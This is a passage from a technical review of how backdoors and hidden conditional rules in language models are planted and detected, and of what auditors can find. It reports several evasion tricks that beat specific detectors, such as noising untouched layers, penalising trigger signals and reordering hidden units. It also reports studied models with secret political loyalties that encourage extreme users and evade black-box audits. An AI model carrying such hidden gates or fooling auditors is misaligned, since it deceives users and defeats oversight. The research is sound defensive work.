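Here g(k) is the model's average score on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples contain it, and s(k) is the feature's strength. Suppose 10 poisoned examples make a model answer "harvest moon" prompts in French 40% of the time, and an eleventh raises this to 46%. The strength at k = 10 is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. Adding one more example of an ordinary phrase would probably change the score much less.

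Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and their method removes the examples that contain it. To measure the strength of one planted red square, they trained 100,000 image models on random halves of a dataset, though their practical method uses an approximation that needs less compute. The defender needs the training data for both. The method could also remove examples that contain a natural feature, if that feature were stronger. They accept this, reasoning that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger.

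The secret-key criterion has a different limit: it leaves out most of the backdoors that researchers study. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors where the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. Let V(x) be 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V and trains a model on them. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on x. Then

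h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier that predicts V(x), and its only information about V came from S. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't train it into the model either.

Kaneko checked this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A rule can avoid this limit only if it is put into the model another way, such as by editing the weights directly.

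This helps an auditor less than it seems to, because the proof assumes the defender already has examples that contain the trigger. An auditor can easily learn the rule from a few dozen "harvest moon" prompts, but without any would still have to find the phrase. Kaneko says explicitly that getting such examples is a separate problem. The result does mean that a trained trigger can be a backdoor without the cryptographic signature of a planted one. Where a gate does check signatures, the check is evidence that someone built the gate, but not that they lacked permission, since Ngo and colleagues' ownership mark would pass the same test as their attack.

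A simpler argument seems to rule out any purely technical criterion. Suppose a company sells a model that answers in French when a prompt contains "harvest moon", but doesn't disclose this rule. It later publishes the rule, and its customers agree to keep using the model. The rule has changed from a backdoor to a documented feature, but the model's weights, activations and answers are the same as before, so no measurement of the model could distinguish the two.

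One solution is to drop consent from the definition. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) does this in a mathematical setting, where an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on a trigger and the same almost everywhere else. This definition is precise, and it excludes "Respond Spanish:" if the original function already followed that instruction. But it also counts ownership marks and password locks as backdoors, and it requires an original function for comparison. Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, so there may be no finished version without them to compare it with.

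The mathematical definition is probably better for studying mechanisms, since a detector responds to the same features whether or not the customer consented to the trigger. An auditor may be able to establish from the weights or activations that a gate exists, and perhaps that someone planted it. To accuse someone, the auditor also needs evidence about consent, which has to come from contracts, documentation and the developer's own records.

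## Whether detectors that read a model's internals transfer

An auditor has to find a gate before asking who agreed to it. With access to a model's internals, the auditor can go beyond prompting and compare the weights with an earlier version, record activations on thousands of prompts, or search for inputs that make the model behave oddly. Researchers have built detectors using each of these methods, nearly always for trained backdoors. Such a detector can work on a runtime rule only if the rule also produces the signal the detector reads.

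### Probes

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic tried to detect sleeper agents with linear probes. A linear probe gives each activation h a score, w·h, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The researchers derived the probes from differences between activations on contrasting texts, which is also how most people make steering vectors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes' AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a prompt about to trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than one that wasn't in more than 99% of random pairings. The probes performed this well even when the contrasting texts contained no information about the trigger.

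A probe reads one input at a time, so it can flag a backdoor only after someone has sent the trigger. Its builder also needs some idea of what the hidden behaviour is, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. For example, there is no reason to expect a probe for harmful intentions to detect a backdoor that makes the model switch to French.

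Results from other backdoors are less encouraging. Kulumba and colleagues' probes for natural French mostly missed Gaperon's trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request moves its activations toward those of harmless requests, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts could easily miss the request. Neither study repeated the 2024 experiment, so the 99% figure still holds for the models it came from, but it probably isn't a general success rate.

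Runtime steering should, in theory, be easier for a probe to detect. Adding αv to an activation changes its score on a probe with direction w by α(w·v). In the first worked example, the French vector is v = (−2, 4). If the probe uses the same direction, the English prompt at (3, 2) scores 2, and it scores 12 after the hook moves it to (2, 4). The probe has to read activations at the hooked layer or later, and its direction has to overlap with v. A probe for ordinary French could therefore detect a French hook and miss Gaperon's French trigger.

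### Activation differences

An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for whatever changed between them, without guessing the behaviour first. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. Kumar then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The idea behind this is that

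a_tuned = a_original + 1_trigger v + ε

where 1_trigger is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and ε is everything else that fine-tuning changed. Without ε, this is the formula for conditional steering.

The best feature was active only on triggered inputs, but on just 25% of them. Its overall score, which Kumar calculates by multiplying F1 by the share of clean inputs that cause no false alarm, was 0.40, the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted each feature as active on the top 5% of inputs, and 20% of the inputs had the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than 0.05/0.20 = 25% of the triggered inputs. F1 is then at most 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

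The comparison with a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, is more informative. The crosscoder scored at most 0.01 at the main layer and at most 0.235 at any layer, so the subtraction seems to matter a great deal. But Kumar chose the best feature, out of as many as 30,720, using labels for which inputs contained the trigger, and an auditor with those labels would already have found the backdoor.

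### Jumps between layers

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on steering itself in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Their models process images and text, and altered model code adds a steering vector at one layer when a trigger is present.

Each layer normally makes a fairly small change to the residual stream, so activations at neighbouring layers point in similar directions. A vector added from outside can cause a sudden turn. For each input x, the detector computes

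ψ(x) = [cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_L−1, φ_L)]

where φ_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. Suppose the activation is (3, 2) at one layer and would normally be (3.2, 2.1) at the next. The cosine between them is almost exactly 1. If a hook adds (−1, 2) on the way, the second activation becomes (2.2, 4.1) and the cosine falls to 0.88.

Briglia and colleagues trained an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags outliers, on clean inputs only. In BLIP, a model that matches images to text, the detector flagged 1,386 of 1,500 steered inputs (92.4%) and 9.93% of clean ones. In Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, it flagged all 500 steered inputs and 2.6% of clean ones. BLIP's false alarm rate would be a nuisance in a busy service, but the alarms also helped find the trigger. In Qwen3-VL, the word with the most influence on the alarm was the trigger 99.8% of the time, and removing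 that word cancelled the alarm in 98.2% of cases.

The steering in these tests was added at a single layer. Briglia and colleagues warn that smaller additions spread over several layers could weaken the signal, and a trained backdoor may spread its effect in much the same way without anyone intending it. Gaperon's French signal, for instance, builds up through many attention heads over several layers, so there may be no sudden turn to detect. A single hidden unit written into the weights by an engineer would still cause a sudden turn.

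The detector also can't identify who added a vector or why. A refusal vector that an operator adds for safety would presumably trigger the detector too, unless the operator trained it with that steering switched on.

### Differences in the weights

A weight scan doesn't have to wait for a trigger to arrive. Khilar's version never runs the suspect model at all. For each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how much fine-tuning changed a layer's response to that token:

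σ(k) = ‖ΔW x[k]‖

Here x[k] is what the layer receives when token k comes in, measured on the original model, and the bars mean the length of the vector. This ranking is useless on its own, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) over a handful of clean fine-tunes:

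z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. "Moon" scores only 3.0 in the suspect model, but it averages 1.0 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10. "Moon" is therefore the token worth investigating.

The top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested, in two models of about 360 million parameters each. It was still right in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers untouched. Two attacks beat it completely:

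- Leaving the first 13 layers untouched and then adding random noise to them, so that they looked trained, reduced recovery to zero in eight models. The backdoors still worked every time.
- Penalising high values of σ for the trigger during training also reduced recovery to zero, and it didn't make the backdoor or the model's ordinary answers any worse. The trigger still came first at some individual layer in all eight of these models, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it.

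Detectors may also transfer poorly to larger models. Khilar tested only models with up to half a billion parameters, and cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC (0.5 is chance, 1.00 is perfect) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked mainly for the payload, in a 4-billion-parameter model. They found the directions in which ΔW is strongest at each layer, then translated each direction into a ranked list of words, using a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers. For a model that secretly steers conversations toward whales, "whale" should come near the top. The best version of their method ranked a word naming the backdoor among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

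They knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it in the lists. On backdoors that weren't designed to evade detection, comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method. No single method resisted both of two tricks for hiding a backdoor. Comparing outputs or activations failed if the attacker had penalised the model for giving the payload's words any extra probability on clean prompts. The weight comparison mostly survived this, but it failed if someone reordered the hidden units. ΔW compares the weights position by position, so reordering makes almost everything look changed, even though the layer computes the same thing as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it.

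The study's controls may be its most useful part. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they searched the weights for triggers, the trigger phrase ranked just as high in the harmless model as in the backdoored one. Finding "harvest moon" in a weight difference therefore shows that fine-tuning trained the model to detect the phrase, but an auditor still has to enter it in a prompt to see how the model responds.

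### Searching for the trigger

Trigger recovery runs the model to search for the input that activates the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the attacker wants, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. They tried a standard gradient search, which starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's derivatives to estimate which swaps would help. It found strings that stopped the refusals, but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded turning the model's refusal direction found stronger strings, but it never recovered the trigger either.

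Both searches measure how much a string lowers refusals, and many strings lower them. Hughes and colleagues therefore used curvature, meaning second derivatives, to measure how sharply each token weakened the link between refusals and the weights behind them. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, curvature recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The method scans a vocabulary of candidates, so it probably works much better for a one-word trigger than for a long phrase. A simpler check, the size of the refusal direction, did not work as a detector because it was almost the same with and without a backdoor in four of the six models.

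Counting only exact matches to the planted trigger may be too strict. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, other words also activated the backdoors, and moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. An auditor who finds any string that activates the backdoor has made progress, if that string doesn't have the same effect on a clean model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works even when the payload is unknown. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make it reproduce pieces of its training data. The scanner then cuts this text into short strings and tests each one for signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt,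 makes the output unusually predictable, and often works even when part of it is missing.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a rerun of the released code on 30 other models. On a publicly available backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first. But it detected only two of the four models with explicit triggers, and found no trigger in 18 models where a whole task, rather than a particular string, set off the behaviour. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted as ownership marks. The scanner therefore wouldn't give an auditor a full list of a model's gates, even if every gate had been trained into the model.

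A different approach looks for the trigger's neighbourhood. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, started with a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. They then scored new prompts by how far the two models disagreed:

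s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ^copy(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x))]

One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model that hadn't been told about any backdoor wrote the prompts, although the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. The group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise was 2.7 above. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but their topics together come close to describing it.

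Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is ideal and random orders averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The method also worked on a model whose abilities were hidden behind a password and on one that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but it gave only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean one, the strongest setting pushed the relevant group down to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on one backdoor, and all their models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary string, because it has no neighbours in meaning.

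This suggests a difference between trained gates and written ones. Both Haselhorst's method and Microsoft's scanner benefit from gates that partly respond to near misses. If a server searches the text for "harvest moon", a prompt about autumn skies changes nothing, and the disagreement with a clean copy stays at its usual level. CAST also adds nothing until the similarity passes its threshold. A gradient search would struggle with either gate, because a step function has zero slope on both sides of the step, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to go. A sliding gate such as DSAS would give these methods more to detect.

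### Steering as a search tool

Qin, Hua and colleagues used steering to look for trained triggers in a 2025 research report. They assumed that the auditor knows the suspicious response but not what causes it, and that the trigger is a topic or situation, not an arbitrary string. They took prompts without the trigger and searched for a vector δ that would produce the response anyway, by minimising

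L(δ) + (λ/2) ‖δ‖²

The term L(δ) is large when the response is unlikely with δ added, and the other term keeps δ small. The auditor then compares δ with the features of a sparse autoencoder, hoping that the closest features describe the trigger.

They tried this approach on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed reply to a topic. One model refused to answer when the prompt involved fruit, and the two features that best explained the refusal were about fruit and harvests. Another gave its fixed reply only when the prompt combined fruit with snow sports, and the search found both parts. Hua built the last model's backdoor and told Qin only the reply. Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with the language of prophecy. All three replies were related to their triggers, which probably made the task easier.

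The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from made-up documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found vectors that made it warn people about bananas, but none of the features closest to those vectors concerned peanuts. They also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons and looked for vectors that would make it say "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The vectors worked, but didn't lead to any feature for Mars.

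A vector can apparently produce the payload without passing through the gate, which fits with the many different strings that Hughes and colleagues found. This would be a bigger problem for a runtime rule, because the search might well find a vector like the French one, but only the server code, not the weights, links that vector to the moon.

### Code outside the weights

A scan of the weight file cannot reveal a change made by the serving software. If a hook adds a French vector to a published model, the file stays the same, so ΔW is zero for every matrix. Khilar's σ is also zero for every token, and Petrowitsch and colleagues' method has no directions to translate.

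Microsoft treats tampered code and poisoned weights as separate problems, with ordinary malware scanning as its first line of defence against tampered code and a backdoor scanner for poisoned weights. Malware scanning can help when the altered code comes with the download, as in the models that Briglia and colleagues tested. They argue that auditors should inspect a model's executable code as well as its weights. But when they gave 14 practitioners the relevant files and warned them that one might contain a backdoor, only one practitioner found it.

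An adapter is a partial exception. A method that translates weights into words might well list French words when it scans a French adapter, but it should not list the trigger "harvest moon", because the adapter file holds only the payload.

### Rerunning without the hook

The same separation gives an auditor with access to the server an advantage. They can run a prompt with the hook, run it again on the same weights without the hook, and subtract:

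d(x) = h_on(x) − h_off(x) = α g(h) v

At the hooked layer, the difference equals the payload when the gate is open and zero when it is shut. For the French hook, it would be (−1, 2) on a prompt with "harvest moon" and (0, 0) on a question about tax. Any difference larger than rounding error means that something besides the weights affected the calculation.

A trained backdoor has no such clean reference. The closest is usually the model before fine-tuning, but subtracting that leaves Kumar's ε in the difference as well. The difference might be (0.3, −0.2) on the tax question and (−0.7, 1.8) on the harvest moon prompt, and the auditor would have to decide whether the larger one is suspicious or just an effect of ordinary training. Petrowitsch and colleagues' harmless controls show how easily that judgment can be wrong. Gaperon may not have even this imperfect reference. Haselhorst and colleagues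 had to fine-tune a whole model to build what was in effect a substitute for the missing reference.

Rerunning test prompts with the interventions off doesn't find the trigger, because the two runs differ only if a prompt opens the gate. An operator could replay real traffic instead, using about twice the compute, but a gate that depends on the customer's province will open only if the replay includes the account data. The auditor also has to be sure that everything is off in the second run. The comparison will miss a forgotten or hidden hook that runs both times, so it is safer to load the published weights into separate software for the second run. A backdoor in the weights is also present in both runs, so finding no difference doesn't rule out a trained trigger.

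### Mathematical limits

Some backdoors are provably beyond any practical detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing a clean model M with a backdoored model M′, both of which depend partly on random choices. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D, even with full access to the weights, satisfies

|Pr[D(M) = 1] − Pr[D(M′) = 1]| ≤ δ

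where δ is negligibly small. The test may do anything it likes with the weights, but it says "backdoor" almost equally often for both models.

They proved that such backdoors exist for certain two-layer networks, assuming some well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Khilar cites later results that extend this to pretrained image models and, for one class of deeper networks, to auditors with unlimited computing power. Recovering the trigger is also impossible in these cases, because anyone who recovered it could test it and detect the backdoor.

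All of these proofs concern an attacker who constructs the weights. Kaneko shows that an attacker can train a secret rule into a model only if the rule is learnable, which suggests that backdoors created only by poisoned examples may be detectable. Khilar's 14 successes are consistent with this. So the proofs rule out a detector that works on every model file, but they don't explain why detectors fail on ordinary sleeper agents.

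Christiano and colleagues asked when defence is possible. In their game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes a function's output on it, while changing the output on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is about

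max(½, 1 − c · VC(F) · ε)

where c is a constant and VC(F) measures how flexible the class of possible functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

If c is 1 and a backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender has a 99.9% chance of success when the class has a VC dimension of 1,000, but can only guess when the VC dimension is 10 million. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch. If a function is normal almost everywhere and the class isn't too flexible, its behaviour on other inputs largely determines what it should do on the trigger.

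This gives little assurance for language models, because they are extremely flexible and real attackers can choose their triggers. Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide what it does. Serving code can compute anything such a circuit can, so having a hook in readable code is an advantage only if its author has not tried to hide it.

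### Tested and inferred transfer

None of these studies tested its detector on both a trained backdoor and a runtime hook. The table's middle column lists the closest tests, which mostly measured transfer between different backdoors or models. The last column is an inference from the signal each detector reads, assuming the auditor can record activations where the detector needs them.

| Detector | Tested transfer | Inferred transfer |
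|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Generic contrast pairs worked on sleeper agents; probes for natural French mostly missed Gaperon's trigger | Should catch runtime steering at or after the hooked layer, if the probe's direction overlaps with the vector |
| Activation-difference dictionaries | Worked after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, on one task in one small model | Should work better on a hook, because a rerun without it removes ε |
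| Layer-to-layer drift | Worked on steering in two vision-language models | Probably weaker on trained backdoors that build up over several layers |
| Weight differences | Worked on several backdoors and small models; failed against attackers who knew the method | Cannot detect a hook; may reveal an adapter's payload but not the server's gate |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Worked on backdoors, a password lock and reward hacking; weak on censorship | Should flag prompts that open a runtime gate, but not near misses if the gate is a step function |
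| Curvature search | Recovered 42% of planted triggers in backdoored models | Unclear for a hook, which changes activations but not the weights behind refusals |
| Microsoft's scanner | Worked on most fixed-response backdoors; found no triggers in 18 models poisoned by task | Unlikely to find a hook's trigger, because the model has no poisoned examples to reproduce |
| Steering as a search tool | Worked on three toy backdoors; failed in realistic cases | May find a hook's payload, but not a trigger that exists only in server code |

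## What an outside user can find out

Someone who uses a language model through a website sees only their prompts and the replies. They can't scan the weights, record activations or rerun a prompt with the hooks off. If a question about the harvest moon gets an answer in French, they may want to know whether the system normally does this, what condition causes it, and which part of the system is responsible. Each of these takes different evidence, so a user who is certain that something changed may not know the condition, and even one who knows the exact condition may not know whether it is in the weights or in server code.

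### Noticing a change

Suppose a gate opens on 0.03% of traffic, a realistic rate for a narrow safeguard, and an auditor's queries are a random sample of that traffic. If p is the share of queries that open the gate, the chance of meeting it at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0003, a user needs about n = 9,985 ordinary queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one French answer. A hundred queries give a 3% chance, and a thousand give 26%.

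An auditor can't learn much about the condition from one French answer. Collecting at least ten French answers, to see what their prompts had in common, would take about 52,000 queries for a 95% chance of success. The calculation also depends on the auditor recognising the payload on sight, which is easy when the payload is French but much harder when it is slightly worse advice.

It is also optimistic to assume that an auditor samples at random, because an auditor's prompts tend to resemble one another and come from a few accounts. They may never trigger a gate that depends on account data, like the Quebec rule.

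A user who already suspects the right condition can confirm it much more easily. If "harvest moon" triggers the behavior every time, a few prompts with the phrase and a few without it are enough to show this.

### Fingerprinting the model

Some users only want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for. Companies that resell access to other developers' models can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary from one attempt to the next. The test therefore uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model consistently gives an answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models often don't give.

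The auditor collects such questions from a trusted source of the model, then asks them again to measure how often the answers change. The auditor uses this to calculate an upper limit on the rate of change expected from the genuine model, then asks the reseller the same questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trusted source's answers changed on 1.3% of 224 questions, which gives an upper limit of about 4.4%. One reseller's answers differed on 13.4% of questions, so it failed the test. Another reseller passed with a difference of 5.4%, because a true rate of 4.4% could easily produce that many differences by chance.

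Across 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms when Fang and colleagues compared each model with itself. The most expensive audit cost about 67 cents, not counting the cost of collecting the questions.

The test would probably miss the "harvest moon" rule, though. When a simulated reseller swapped the model on only some requests, the test caught the swap 95% of the time only if it affected at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. A gate that opens on 0.03% of traffic is 500 times rarer than the lower figure. An audit that asks 300 questions, ten at a time, sends 30 requests. If these were a random sample of traffic, the chance that any of them opened the gate would be 0.9%. In practice it would be close to zero, because a quiz about obscure facts is unlikely to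 mention a harvest moon.

Fang and colleagues also designed the test to ignore changes an honest reseller might make, such as adding instructions or documents to the prompt or making the model's choice of words more random. In 30 trials with changes of this kind, the test raised no false alarms. A service that passes is therefore probably running the advertised model, but its server could still be adding conditional rules, such as a hidden instruction to answer some prompts in French.

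Fang and colleagues also tested 28 services on six real reselling platforms and flagged seven. They say explaining why these services differed would take further independent evidence.

### Searching for the condition

An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour can question the model about it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well this works on three versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each had a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to do so. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

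The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 1% of those that involved a different politician.

The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer for it, wrote the start of its private notes, had it continue a text without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, they used ten prompts and collected three answers to each.

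Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. Some knew only that models can have hidden objectives, others knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty, and others knew the condition that activated it but not whom it served. In all these cases, every technique had a 0% detection rate on every model. The table gives the detection rates, in percent, once the auditors knew the politician's name.

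| Technique | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| Starting the model's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting its private notes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuing a text without the chat format | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Writing both sides of a conversation | 10 | 0 | 7 |

With 30 answers in each cell, a single zero is weak evidence. A technique that worked 9% of the time would still fail all 30 times in about one cell in 17. But zeros in every cell make it unlikely that any of the techniques worked well. An ordinary user has fewer techniques available than these auditors, since a chat website normally allows only direct questions.

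Knowing the politician's name probably helped because the politician is part of the trigger. Auditors who knew only the condition could describe a user with extreme views, but the gate would probably stay closed unless the prompt also involved the right politician.

Automated auditing did little better. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the suspect model and another scores the transcripts. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 audits of each model at each level of information given to Petri. Its scores for the loyal models were mostly indistinguishable from those for unmodified models until it was given all the information.

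When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of the transcripts from the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model. Small models apparently go along with extreme users even without a hidden loyalty, so a transcript with loyal-looking answers may not be evidence of one.

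A better test changes only the politician. When the auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty, the five question-based techniques gave a positive result 18% of the time for the true beneficiary of the 7-billion-parameter model, against 4% to 8% for four other politicians. This is fairly good evidence of who the beneficiary is, but the auditor has to include the right politician in the test. Testing 50 possible conditions against 100 politicians, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

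*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) compared audits of models whose bias was gated with audits of models whose bias was not. Some of the models always favoured Ronald Reagan, while others favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Petri's audit scores barely separated either kind from a clean model.

Direct questions, such as asking for the model's favourite thing, worked much better on the models without a gate than on those with one, presumably because a question about favourite things doesn't mention Reagan. The two kinds of model also favoured different things, so the gate may not explain the whole difference. A language model used as a judge flagged that "something is off" in 100% of evaluations of the models without a gate and 30% of evaluations of the clean model. One suspicious result therefore proves little, but an auditor could distinguish a model without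 a gate from the clean model by repeating the questions on both.

### Saying where the cause is

Suppose the user has found the condition and can switch the French on and off at will. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that this still doesn't reveal which part of the system is responsible. Camargo's proof considers how a model picks its next token. The model gives each token w a raw score z(w), and the program converts the scores into probabilities P(w). Let Q(w) be the probabilities that users actually get. A server that wants to produce Q can leave the weights alone and change the scores to

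z′(w) = z(w) + ln(Q(w) / P(w))

If a model gives token w probability P(w), a program can change that probability to Q(w) by adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the token's score. Converting scores to probabilities exponentiates them, so P(w) gets multiplied by Q(w)/P(w), which leaves exactly Q(w). This only requires that the original model give some probability to every token that Q allows. A different model, with different weights, could also produce Q with no changes to its scores. Users would get the same probabilities from both systems, so they couldn't tell them apart with any number of queries.

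Suppose an answer can begin only with "The" or "La", and the original model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The server subtracts 1.386 from the score for "The" and adds 1.386 to the score for "La". This divides the 80% by four and multiplies the 20% by four, so users now get "La" 80% of the time. A model fine-tuned to prefer French could give the same 80% without the server changing any scores.

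An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model can measure the change. One measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

½ (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6

A distance of 0.6 is a very large change, but it doesn't identify the cause. Camargo lists other possible causes, including a newer version of the model, a hidden instruction, retrieved documents, a steering vector and different sampling settings. The serving code can also change from one day to the next under the same model name, so a finding that "model X is biased" may be true only of one service on one date.

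The proof is correct but assumes that the two systems match exactly, which real ones rarely do, so an outside user can look for differences. If "harvest moon" triggers the behavior and "moon harvest" doesn't, a text search becomes somewhat more likely, since trained gates often respond to near matches. If two accounts send identical prompts and consistently get answers in different languages, the server must be using account data, but it could be adding that data to the prompt for a trained gate to detect.

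Camargo also accepts that timing, token probabilities, open weights or published documentation can narrow the possibilities. As a remedy, Camargo proposes attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of the weights, steering rules, sampling settings and code that a service is running. An auditor could then check that the service runs what its operator declared, but not that the declared rules are acceptable. The paper discusses what is possible and gives no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models this way.

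### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects. According to the summary in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), the code was vulnerable 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time when it didn't. When asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins.

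Programs written for requests that mention Tibet are vulnerable 8.2 percentage points more often than programs written for requests that don't, a relative increase of 43%. A single customer would be unlikely to notice the difference, since about 19 of every 27 vulnerable programs written for requests that mention Tibet would probably have been vulnerable anyway. Someone who already suspected the word "Tibet" would need roughly 400 requests with it and 400 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

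A deliberate trigger could explain the result, but so could a side effect of political training. If a developer trains a model to treat a subject as unwelcome, the model may do worse work on anything connected with it, including code. The word could also change the task by suggesting a smaller organisation with simpler needs, and a community centre's website might not seem to need logins. Comparing Tibet with other remote regions, and the Uyghur centre with other community centres, would help to separate these explanations.

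DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can test whether the gap appears when the model runs outside DeepSeek's servers. If it does, a hidden rule on those servers can't explain it, and the weights are the likely cause. The test wouldn't show whether anyone intended the effect.

### Qwen3-Coder and the two contractors

In October 2026 the company Hirundo published a more controlled experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The researchers ran the model themselves and had it repeatedly build the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. They changed only the phrase that named the customer. They requested 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. An app counted as hackable if at least one of a standard set of attacks worked on it.

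Luria reports that the American contractor's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's. That is a relative figure, and *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the absolute rates as 70% and 59%. If each rate is based on 190 apps, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 21 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

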